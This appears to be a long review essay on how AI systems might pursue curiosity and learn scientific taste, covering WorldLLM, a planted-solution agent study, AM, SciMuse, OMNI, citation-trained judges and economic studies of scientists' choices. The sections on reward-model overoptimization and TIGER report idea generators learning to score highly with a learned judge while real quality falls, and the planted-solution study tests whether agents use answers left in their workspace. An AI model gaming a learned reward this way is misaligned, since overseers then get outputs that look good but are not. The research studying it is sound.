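The main objection to this argument is that language models do learn from what is in their prompt. If a prompt contains 50 readings from instrument C, a good model will predict the next one better than it would have without them. Some researchers describe this as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this kind of learning can meet the first two requirements, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses whatever it has learned when the text no longer fits in the prompt.

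That reply accurately describes many current agents, but it also answers most of the complaint about fixed functions. Bayes' rule is also a fixed function from observations to beliefs. The ideal information-seeking agent applies the same rule and the same plan throughout its life, and no one would call it incurious. What matters is whether the function leads the agent to informative experiments, and training might produce one that does. Losing text is also partly a practical problem, since an agent can save its conclusions in a file and reread them later.

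*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns in roughly this way. A small language model, which is never retrained, predicts events in a text game using a list of theories written in ordinary English. In the game, water makes seeds grow, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore, and two grown plants feed a big one. A second copy of the model proposes revised theories. The program keeps a revision if it leads the first copy to assign a higher probability to the recorded events, and sometimes keeps a slightly worse one to avoid getting stuck. A separate agent plays the game to collect new events.

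The researchers first tried the system with hand-written rules for playing. Adding theories to the prompt improved the model's predictions for every type of event. Rules that moved from easy events to hard ones worked about as well as collecting exactly the mix of events in the final test, while going straight for the hardest events worked less well. They then replaced the rules with agents that sought either prediction error, measured as surprisal under the current theories, or learning progress, measured as follows:

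learning progress = | log P(event, given the old theories) − log P(event, given the current theories) |

Amayuelas and colleagues also tried averaging learning progress over six hand-defined types of event. They report that prediction error worked best, and that learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. The game's rules for growing things are fixed, so the game probably contained little of the noise that usually traps an agent rewarded for prediction error. A different risk is that the vertical bars in the formula reward forgetting as well as learning, so a system whose theories kept switching between two versions would receive a reward at every switch.

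Other evidence on learning within the prompt is mixed. In *Can in-context learning support intrinsic curiosity?*, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose whatever most improved the predictions of a model with fixed weights that learns from its prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues report that this worked only when the agent's actions did not alter its environment. The method would therefore suit an astronomer choosing where to point a telescope better than a chemist whose experiments use up her sample.

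In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents follow up useful things they come across. They placed complete solutions in plain view in three standard sets of computer tasks, for example as a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder. The table gives the range across three models.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
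|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday jobs in simulated apps | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

In about 98% of runs in the simulated apps, one model saw a line stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in only about 0.5% of runs. On the command-line tasks, raising the same model's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its use of the solution from 11% to 37% of runs. Giving agents a specialized editing tool made them less likely to use the solutions they had found, perhaps because they went straight to familiar routines. Telling agents to explore first raised success rates by about 2.6 points on the original tasks, which contained no planted solutions.

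The training data also affected the results. On the app tasks, a model trained only on similar tasks solved 44% at the first attempt, while one trained on a broader range solved 35%. But the narrowly trained model used the planted solution less often, and when each model had ten attempts, it solved slightly fewer tasks, 66% against 69%. Narrow training seems to have taught it one good approach but made it explore less.

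Engländer and colleagues call what is missing "environmental curiosity". But the rates alone don't show why an agent leaves a solution unopened. It may lack curiosity, or it could be avoiding the solution because it was trained not to cheat. Planting a useful clue instead of an answer would separate these explanations. The study tested models well behind the strongest of late 2026, so its exact figures may not hold for newer agents.

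### Who chooses the dataset and the question

In each of these systems, people drew the boundaries before the program began to choose.

| System | People chose | The program chose |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet robot | The oils and the two measurements | Targets and recipes |
| AutoDiscovery, both versions | The dataset, the reward and the instructions | Hypotheses and analyses |
| WorldLLM | The game and the rewards | Actions and theories |
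| Agents in the planted-solution tests | The task | The steps toward it |

Amayuelas and colleagues think AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions, because nobody gives it a research goal. But AutoDiscovery instructs the model to think of "a creative and interesting new experiment". The reward for surprise only ranks what the model proposes, so part of the judgement about what is interesting happens before the formula applies. That part comes from the model's training, and therefore indirectly from the people who wrote its training texts.

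The dataset also limits which hypotheses the program can test, because someone chose which columns to record, usually to answer a question of their own. If Grizou and colleagues had given AutoDiscovery the results of their first three runs, it could have tested hundreds of hypotheses about oils and speeds, but not whether room temperature mattered, because nobody had recorded it.

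## Writing or learning a measure of what scientists find interesting

AutoDiscovery relied on a language model to propose interesting hypotheses, which a formula then ranked. A programmer can also build a score for that first step, either by writing rules for what makes an idea interesting or by collecting people's judgements and training a model to reproduce them.

### Rules for interesting mathematics

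In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics without a problem to solve. It started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly concerning sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules created new concepts, for example by loosening a definition. Others scored concepts for interest, with a higher score for an unexpected connection to something AM had already stored. AM kept a list of possible tasks, rated each by the reasons for doing it, and worked on the highest-rated one.

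One of AM's rules was to study the inputs for which an operation gives an extreme result. After AM had defined the divisors of a number, it followed this rule and collected numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM later conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

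After that AM found little of value. Lenat explained that he had written its rules for sets, so fewer of them applied once it moved on to numbers, and it could not write new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown added another reason. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language built around lists, so a small change to one program often produced another meaningful concept. For example, deleting one test from a program that checks whether two lists are equal leaves a program that checks whether they have the same length. AM got its idea of number this way. In more advanced mathematics the definitions are longer, and small changes mostly produce nonsense. Some of AM's apparent taste therefore came from its notation. It is hard to say how much, because Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat's published account did not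 match what the program did.

IBM's Chef Watson used no such rules and maximized only two quantities, a recipe's Bayesian surprise and its predicted pleasantness. According to Krenn and Champion, the team calculated pleasantness from the chemistry of flavour compounds and records of how pleasant people had found them. Neither quantity would be enough alone. A recipe of thirty random ingredients would probably be very surprising and taste awful, while vanilla ice cream is pleasant but would not change a model of recipes.

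The IBM team could estimate how pleasant a new dish would be from people's existing ratings of its parts. Nobody has such ratings for the parts of a scientific question, and they might not predict how interesting the whole question is anyway, since a good question can connect two dull subjects.

### What group leaders found interesting

Krenn's group has tried to collect the missing ratings. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, which uses a network of 123,128 scientific concepts. Two concepts are linked if they appear together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. To suggest a project, SciMuse usually takes one concept from each of two researchers' recent work and prompts GPT-4 to combine them.

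At the Max Planck Society, a German research organization, 110 group leaders rated 4,451 of these ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). All but six of the leaders worked at natural science institutes. Each leader rated ideas for collaborating with an unnamed colleague. Gu and Krenn take a high rating to mean that an idea deserves more thought, not necessarily that the rater wants to pursue it. By this definition, an idea can be important but too obvious to be interesting, or interesting but impractical.

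The ideas received an average rating of 2.40, and the most common rating was 1. About a quarter received a 4 or 5. In a small comparison, seven PhD students had ten minutes to write each idea. Six group leaders rated the students' ideas about the same as GPT-4's, with averages of 2.47 and 2.50.

Gu and Krenn then looked for network properties that correlated with high ratings. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

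| Property | Correlation with interest |
|---|---|
| Distance between the two researchers' fields | −0.22 |
| How central the rater's own concept is in the network | −0.18 |
| How many other concepts it has links to | −0.17 |
| Total citations | −0.15 |

Group leaders tended to prefer ideas close to their own field that involved less popular concepts, but these tendencies were weak. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. The pattern looks much stronger when Gu and Krenn sort the ideas into 50 groups by distance and plot the averages, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual ideas, which a formula for interest would have to explain. The effect of distance is also ambiguous, since a project with a colleague from a more distant field is further from the rater's own research area.

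Gu and Krenn also tried to predict which ideas would get a 4 or 5. They trained a small neural network on the ratings and 25 properties of the concepts, without showing it the text of any idea. GPT-4o was given no ratings, but it read the ideas and the titles of the rater's recent papers, and chose the more interesting of two ideas tens of thousands of times. The network ranked a randomly chosen high-rated idea above a randomly chosen lower-rated one 63% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Group leaders had given a 4 or 5 to about half of the network's top five ideas, compared with about 24% of all the ideas it was choosing from.

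Doubling the share of good suggestions would be useful to a busy scientist. But Gu and Krenn split the ratings randomly into training and test sets, so the same person's ratings could appear in both. The network may have partly learned to recognize the concepts of people who rate generously.

These results also show why Krenn can partly predict interest but not explain it. The network's inputs describe how popular the concepts are and how closely they are related, but not what the idea proposes to do with them. GPT-4o does read the proposal, but it outputs a choice rather than a rule that someone could write down.

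### Asking a language model what is worth learning

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, gave up on writing such a rule. Their group includes both inventors of novelty search, and they argue that hand-written formulas for interest consistently go wrong when a program optimizes them. An agent that follows learning progress, for instance, could spend forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly new ways. Language models, they suggest, have already absorbed a sense of what people find interesting from the enormous amount people have written. Their program chooses what an agent should practise using

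weight of a task = learning progress × m

where m is 1 if a language model calls the task interesting and 0.001 if it calls it boring. Learning progress is the recent change in the agent's success rate.

They tested this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They started with 15 tasks, such as collecting wood, then added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete.

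| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and repetitive tasks learned, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

The agent that mostly avoided repetitive tasks even learned more of them, presumably because the skills overlap. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and their prompt asked for "interestingly different skills" and included examples. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could recognize repetition. In two further tests, it also recognized tasks that merely combined or reworded others. This is useful because a simple measure of novelty might count "gather wood" and "collect wood" as different, but judging a research question takes more than recognizing repetition.

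In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks. The agent learned 13 of them, compared with 2 for an agent that applied learning progress to randomly generated tasks. Many of the random tasks were too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped more by suggesting achievable tasks than by suggesting interesting ones. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a model to write the code for each new environment, then uses a model again to judge whether the task is interesting compared with the most similar earlier ones.

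Zhang and colleagues expect that training a program to produce tasks the language model calls interesting would eventually make the model's judgement unreliable, an example of Goodhart's law. They propose correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary.

### Learning from citations

Human ratings are slow to collect, while citations already exist for millions of papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train a model called Scientific Judge. They define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and the impact of a paper p as

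I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c₁(p) is the number of citations in the first year, c₂(p) the number in the second, and so on, and E stands for the expected value. Since nobody can observe this whole sum, the training data use the citations each paper has received so far.

Scientific Judge is trained on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and about the same time. In each pair, one paper has at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. The model is given both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

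For testing, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the larger of their two main models, a version of the open model Qwen3.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers like those in the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
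| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the model was relying on simpler clues, such as which laboratories are famous or which topics are fashionable. They tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were connected to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year, and on 245 pairs in which the papers had very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model has evidently learned something more specific than those clues.

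The tests are easier than the choices scientists usually need help with, though. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The review-score test compared papers near the top of the ratings with papers near the bottom, typically 6.1 points apart on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so a strong general model may already have most of the same knowledge.

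### From judging papers to proposing ideas

The researchers then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, which proposes ideas:

1. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract.
2. The judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons.
3. Each idea earns a reward equal to the share of its seven comparisons that it won.
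4. Training makes ideas like the winners more likely.

The reward is only relative, so the best of eight bad ideas can still earn the maximum of 1.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote between ideas from Scientific Thinker and ideas from the same model before training. Scientific Thinker's ideas won for 81.5% of 200 papers. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the trained model's ideas still won for 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data.

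No scientist rated these ideas, and nobody carried them out. The three models also predicted which of two papers would have more citations, the same question the judge was trained on. In defence of this method, the researchers report that the same vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real abstracts describe completed work, while an idea generator can produce an abstract claiming any result, such as a room-temperature superconductor, which would deserve thousands of citations if it were true.

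### When a learned judge becomes the target

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) measured what happens when a program optimizes a learned judge too hard, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human opinion, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they produced many answers and picked the one with the highest score, the real improvement approximately followed

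real improvement = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the selection has shifted the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, quality would improve until d reached 5, then decline, and the whole gain would be gone at 10. Anyone who looked only at the smaller model's score would see no sign of the decline.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, include several protections against this. Instead of the taste of a whole community, they try to learn the taste of one researcher at a time. They collected 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated all of them, and the team trained a separate reward model, here called a taste model, on each rater's scores. Each taste model then trained its own small idea generator, using

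reward = predicted taste − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

The safeguards work as follows:

- Before the taste model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain, modest language, so that exciting wording earns nothing.
- A separate model gives the original idea 0 to 4 points each for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each missing point costs a quarter of a point of reward. The faithfulness score should catch the superconductor abstract, because it penalizes ideas that present hoped-for results as facts.
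- Ideas longer than 2,000 characters lose points, since a generator might otherwise raise its score by writing more.
- For the final test, the original rater compares the generator's ideas with GPT-4.1's without knowing which is which. The taste model plays no part in this.

The team tested three of these parts by removing them one at a time, with the language model GPT-5.6 Terra as the rater. Terra preferred ideas from the full system to ideas from a version without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. Without those penalties, the generator had apparently learned to write ideas that Terra's taste model scored highly but Terra itself rated poorly, the failure that Gao and his co-authors describe. The full system won 51 comparisons against a version without the taste model, so general quality checks mattered more than personal taste. It won 45 against a version without the rewriting,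 a margin that could be due to chance.

The evidence from people is weak. One PhD researcher preferred the personal generator's idea to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. If they had chosen by coin toss, results at least this favorable to the personal generator would occur about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively.

The results for the taste models themselves are clearer. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher.

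| Ratings used for training | First PhD researcher | Second PhD researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| A language model's | 54–67% | 46–62% |

Gu and colleagues chose the best version of each taste model using the same ideas they tested it on, which slightly favours the first row. Even so, the two people agreed with each other far more than with the language models. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the taste models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review. But it raises a serious doubt about Scientific Thinker, since the votes of three language models may be weak evidence of what a scientist would prefer.

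### What citations leave out

Citations record what other researchers used or mentioned, which can differ from what interested them. People cite a standard method because they applied it and a mistaken paper in order to correct it. SciMuse offers some direct evidence of this difference. Gu and Krenn generated a third of their ideas from pairs of concepts that another program predicted would attract many citations, and a third from random pairs. The ideas from the first group had an average rating of 2.35, and those from random pairs averaged 2.45. The difference is only weak evidence, at 1.94 standard errors, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if predicted citations were a good measure of interest.

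Citations can also arrive late. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited in the first few years, but more likely to be among the 1% most cited in the long run. These papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, and their extra citations came from other fields.

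Delayed recognition is a problem for the test on papers from 2025. Tong and colleagues used citation counts from July 2026, when those papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. If the pattern from 2001 still holds, the most novel of them had not yet received their eventual recognition, so a judge could score well by undervaluing them. Many of the training papers are older and have had more time to collect citations. The researchers acknowledge delayed impact and suggest modelling how a paper's citations develop.

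In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), Feng Shi and James Evans found that citations do reward some kinds of surprise, at least among published work. They trained a model on tens of millions of papers and patents to predict which keywords, and which cited journals, would occur together. Papers with combinations that the model rated as improbable were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. They could not count the surprising combinations that failed before anyone wrote a paper about them.

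They also found that these successes came most often when scientists from one field published results for readers in a distant one. But the group leaders in the SciMuse survey gave lower ratings to projects with colleagues in distant fields. If both patterns hold generally, an objective trained on scientists' interest would steer scientists away from some of the work that later proves most influential. An objective trained on early citations would also undervalue that work, though for a different reason.

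### What the judges do not yet value

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. A model trained on citations up to 1890 would have given his paper a low score, correctly predicting that it would get little attention over the next few years. After 1900 the same paper deserved a very high score. To give it that score in advance, the model would have needed to predict how biologists' interests would change.

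Modeling each scientist's taste separately would help ideas that a few people already value. Suppose 5 scientists out of 100 give an idea the top rating of 5 and the rest give it a 1. Its average is 1.2, so it ranks below an idea that everyone rates 3. A hundred personal taste models of the kind in TIGER would preserve the five high ratings, though someone would still have to decide which models to follow. They would not help an idea that none of the hundred scientists values. They would also learn only what interests people, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that this need not suit a machine.

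A model that judges papers might do better if its training data included many papers that researchers first neglected and later recognized. Such papers may have something in common, such as the unusual combinations of journals that Wang and his co-authors measured, and a model could learn to look for it. This seems to be the most promising way to train a model to recognize interesting work before scientists do, but it would be hard to test. The training data of a modern language model includes the fact that Mendel was right, so his paper and others like it can't provide a fair test. Researchers would need either a model trained only on older writing or papers newer than the model. With newer papers, they might have to wait decades to find out which neglected ones deserved a higher score.

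## Measuring why scientists make choices that look useless

A model trained on scientists' ratings learns which ideas they like, but not why. Anyone writing an objective needs to know the reasons, because some odd choices may follow a good rule that the objective should include, while others may be mistakes.

### Four senses of "unreasonable"

A project can look unreasonable because nobody can foresee a use for it, as with most number theory for centuries. It can also look unreasonable because it is unlikely to succeed, like the early searches for gravitational waves, or because it could harm the scientist's career. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) gives the example of Andrew Wiles, since a mathematician who works for years on one famous theorem may appear unproductive until he proves it. Finally, a scientist can persist with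 an idea after the evidence has turned against it. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, long after most chemists had accepted Lavoisier's oxygen theory.

A choice can be unreasonable in one of these senses but not in another. Wiles took a large risk with his career, but he had no evidence against the theorem he was trying to prove. Each sense also requires different data. To judge whether a project had a poor chance of success, a researcher needs to know how likely success looked at the time. To judge whether a scientist persisted against the evidence, the researcher needs to know what the scientist believed before and after seeing it. Published papers rarely include either.

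### Four explanations

The best-known defence of research without a foreseeable use is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, a 1939 essay by Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Flexner pointed out that Guglielmo Marconi's radio depended on work on electromagnetic waves by James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had no practical use in mind. This is a reason for society to pay for such work, but it doesn't explain why Maxwell and Hertz did it, which Flexner thought was simply curiosity. His examples come from research that succeeded, so they can't show how often useless-looking work stays useless.

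The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that science can benefit when some researchers work on less promising approaches. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B a 20% chance, independently and however many people use each. If all ten chemists use A, the chance of finding the structure is 60%. If one of them switches to B, it rises to

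1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%

If an employer paid each chemist for using the method most likely to work, the switch would help science but cost the chemist money. In 2003 another philosopher, Michael Strevens, argued that the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, encourages a useful division of labour. When all ten chemists use A, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. The one who switches to B gets it if B works and A either fails or finishes later. If both methods are equally fast, that chance is

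0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 14%

A chemist who wants only fame therefore has a better chance of it with the less promising method. This choice looks unreasonable only if we ignore how many people are already using the other method.

The remaining explanations, which can both be true, are that scientists love understanding for its own sake and that they make mistakes. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture slides, summarizes an argument by the economist Paula Stephan that people may choose scientific careers out of love for the subject, with little information about where those careers lead. Training takes years, job prospects are hard to predict, and students often don't know what jobs recent graduates found. A student who accepts poor prospects may be making a sacrifice for science or may not realize the prospects are poor, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

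### Asking scientists

Asking scientists is a simple way to find out why they choose their work. In *Beauty, Mystery, and Curiosity*, Reilly describes about sixty interviews in which almost all the scientists expressed an intense curiosity about nature. In the later interviews, this curiosity seemed to come from a sense of beauty and mystery. The beauty could be that of an ecosystem, but also the surprising beauty of cancer. The scientists used "mystery" to mean something they could gradually understand better while still appreciating its complexity. This is close to how Krenn and Champion describe interest, as a combination of complexity and comprehensibility.

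The people Reilly interviewed thought that a good scientist wants understanding for its own sake and will make personal sacrifices for it. They also worried that young scientists face pressure to do dull, unsurprising work. These answers suggest that curiosity is a widely shared ideal, but they are weaker evidence that it determines what scientists study. Few people would describe themselves as incurious in an interview about science, and Reilly gives no counts for comparing motives.

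Weschenfelder (2025), in *Choosing What to Study*, asked more directly how scientists choose projects. For a master's thesis, she gave 18 social scientists two questionnaires and interviewed each for about an hour. Curiosity was again a strong motive. Participants disagreed more about recognition, which some considered necessary for a career and others explicitly rejected as a motive. Many said the funding system pushed them toward the projects most likely to win grants.

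The participants also described gaps between the research they wanted to do and the research they did, and attributed these gaps mainly to time, money and institutional incentives. Early-career researchers felt them most strongly. A scientist's sincere statement about motives can therefore be a poor guide to their next project. The sample is small and comes from one group of disciplines, so it can't show how large the gap is among scientists generally.

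One of the questionnaires belongs to a series that Horta and Santos began in 2016. Their first version measured eight tendencies, including a preference for risky discoveries, a preference for established topics, a willingness to work with little funding, and the influence of a mentor. A revised version added two more, for research driven by academic norms and research driven by society's problems. Researchers can use such scores to compare people or sort them into groups. In one study, Santos and Horta separated "cohesive" researchers, who build expertise in one field, from "trailblazing" ones, who expand into other fields and take more risks.

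But the scores don't measure how scientists trade one motive off against another. A scientist with a high score for risky discoveries might still refuse a small pay cut to work on one. An older scheme that Weschenfelder describes has the same limitation. In 1994 Zuckerman and Cole listed three criteria that scientists use to choose problems: how significant the problem is, whether they can solve it, and how long it will take. Significance includes both what matters personally to the scientist and what will impress colleagues, so a single criterion mixes curiosity with ambition.

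### Giving up pay

Economists have come closer to measuring how much scientists value taking part in science by studying how much pay they give up for it. In 2004 Scott Stern compared job offers made to biologists finishing their postdoctoral training, many of whom had more than one offer. Among the offers to a given biologist, those that allowed more participation in science, for example by letting employees publish their results, tended to pay less. This was still true when Stern left out academic jobs.

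Stern's result depended on comparing offers made to the same person, which accounts for differences between individuals. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $90,000 at a firm that lets her publish or $100,000 at one that keeps its research secret. A weaker biologist has offers of $70,000 and $80,000 from similar firms. Publishing costs each of them $10,000. If the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the secret job, someone who looks only at their salaries will conclude that publishing raises pay by $10,000.

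Stern's design also partly addresses the worry that scientists don't know what they are giving up, because these biologists knew the salaries when they chose. But the price it estimates covers more than the pleasure of science. Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence* that scientists may want to publish to get better jobs later, win research funding or contribute to the advance of science. A biologist who accepts $10,000 less this year because her publications will earn her $20,000 more next year is making an investment rather than a sacrifice.

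Market salaries are also a poor measure of how preferences vary. Suppose 30 out of 100 biologists don't care about publishing, and firms have 20 jobs to fill that don't allow it. The firms can hire from those 30 without paying extra, so the market price of publishing will be zero, even if each of the other 70 would give up $20,000 for it.

Sauermann and Roach therefore asked 1,400 junior life scientists directly for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists tended to want more compensation. Scientists' reasons for publishing also helped predict the amount, even after the researchers accounted for how important publishing was to them.

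This is good evidence against assigning all scientists the same "taste for science". But the salaries were hypothetical, and someone who says she would refuse a job might accept it when she has rent to pay.

More recently, in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) measured how much professors value the resources they need for research. They used a survey of active researchers at about 150 major American universities and other institutions of higher education. In hypothetical choices, the median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each additional dollar of research funding and would pay $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work.

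Bertolotti and colleagues use such answers to estimate how productive professors believe themselves to be. In the simplest version of their method,

willingness to pay for one more unit of resources = value of one unit of knowledge × units produced with it

Suppose one professor thinks an extra grant would help her produce two units of knowledge and values each at $100. Another expects to produce only one unit but values it at $200 because he loves the subject. Both would pay $200 for the grant. An economist who assumes that everyone values a unit at $100 will wrongly infer that the second professor also expects to produce two units.

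The full model accounts for some differences between researchers and for the value they place on free time. Its components explain 82% to 96% of the variation in the professors' answers, but a close fit doesn't show that the economists have correctly labeled what they measured. They estimate that, within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. They acknowledge that differences in preferences that the model omits would distort the estimates, so some of this range could reflect how much professors care about their research.

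### Paying scientists to change direction

Another way to put a price on a scientist's choice is to find out how much money would change it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes it runs a competition on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists who entered these competitions with those who did not, looking at how much money was on offer and how similar each competition's topic was to the scientist's earlier publications.

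The logic is easiest to see in a simplified formula:

appeal of a competition = a × expected money − c × distance from past work

The constants a and c measure how strongly money and distance affect the decision to enter, and c/a is the amount of money that compensates a scientist for one unit of distance. Myers's actual model also accounts for competition between applicants, because a larger prize attracts more rivals and reduces each one's chance of winning.

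*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, while a typical competition had only $2 million to $3 million to distribute. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published article's abstract says only that a small change takes a substantial amount of money. The general size of the effect is probably more reliable than any exact dollar figure.

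Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to a scientist's past work affected her decision to enter about 100 times as much for topics in the top percentile of similarity as for those at the 80th. Many topics in the most similar fifth therefore had little attraction for her.

Myers also tested whether winning one of these grants changed what scientists did. Winners probably had better proposals, so simply comparing them with losers would be misleading. But Myers explains in the online appendix that scientific panels judge the proposals, while the money comes from institutes that each cover certain diseases. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute has more money that year. Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer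 to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers describes the whole $4 million as an adjustment cost. A biologist who moves from yeast to brain tumours has to learn new methods, buy equipment and build a reputation among people who don't know her. This cost would be high even if she found both subjects equally interesting, so the figure doesn't isolate how much she loves her subject.

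The money can also be spent only on research. If the median professor's rate of 10 cents per dollar applied to such a large sum, $4 million of funding would be worth about $400,000 of salary to her. This conversion is rough because the two studies covered different people and the second used hypothetical choices. Still, it shows how much the estimated dollar value of a motive depends on whether the scientist is giving up research funding or salary.

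### Risk in published papers

Foster and colleagues studied whether scientists take more risk than their ordinary rewards justify. They built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same abstract. They could then see whether a new paper repeated a known link, linked two known chemicals for the first time, or introduced a chemical new to the network. The figures below come from the 2013 preprint of the study, which a journal published in 2015.

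| Type of research | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 85.8% | 8.38 |
| Makes a new link between known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 |
| Introduces a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 |

The citations are those that a paper received in its first three years, for papers published up to 2002. The riskier papers earned more on average, but some risky projects fail and never produce a paper. If a scientist cares only about expected citations, a risky project is worthwhile when

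its chance of success × its citations ≥ the safe project's chance of success × the safe project's citations

Projects that make a new link therefore have to succeed at least 76% (8.38/11.00) as often as projects that repeat known links. Projects on a new chemical have to succeed at least 65% as often. If 80% of safe projects lead to a paper, then at least 61% of projects on new links and 52% of projects on new chemicals must do so. Foster and colleagues think that risky projects succeed less often than this, so a scientist who wants only citations should usually avoid them.

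But they could not observe how often risky projects fail, so this conclusion depends on their judgement. A three-year count also misses the delayed recognition of novel papers, which might justify the extra risk.

Foster and colleagues also measured the surprisal of each research strategy, meaning how unexpected it was under a simple model of how scientists choose. Strategies that were ten times rarer received 2.26 more citations on average. Surprisal explained 29% of the variation among 100 average citation counts, one for each of five strategies in each of 20 years. It would explain much less of the variation among individual papers.

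To explain why scientists take these risks, the researchers studied the winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry. The winners' papers introduced new chemicals more often than typical papers did. Foster concluded that scientists who innovate may be betting on extraordinary success. "They are playing for posterity," he said in PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015).

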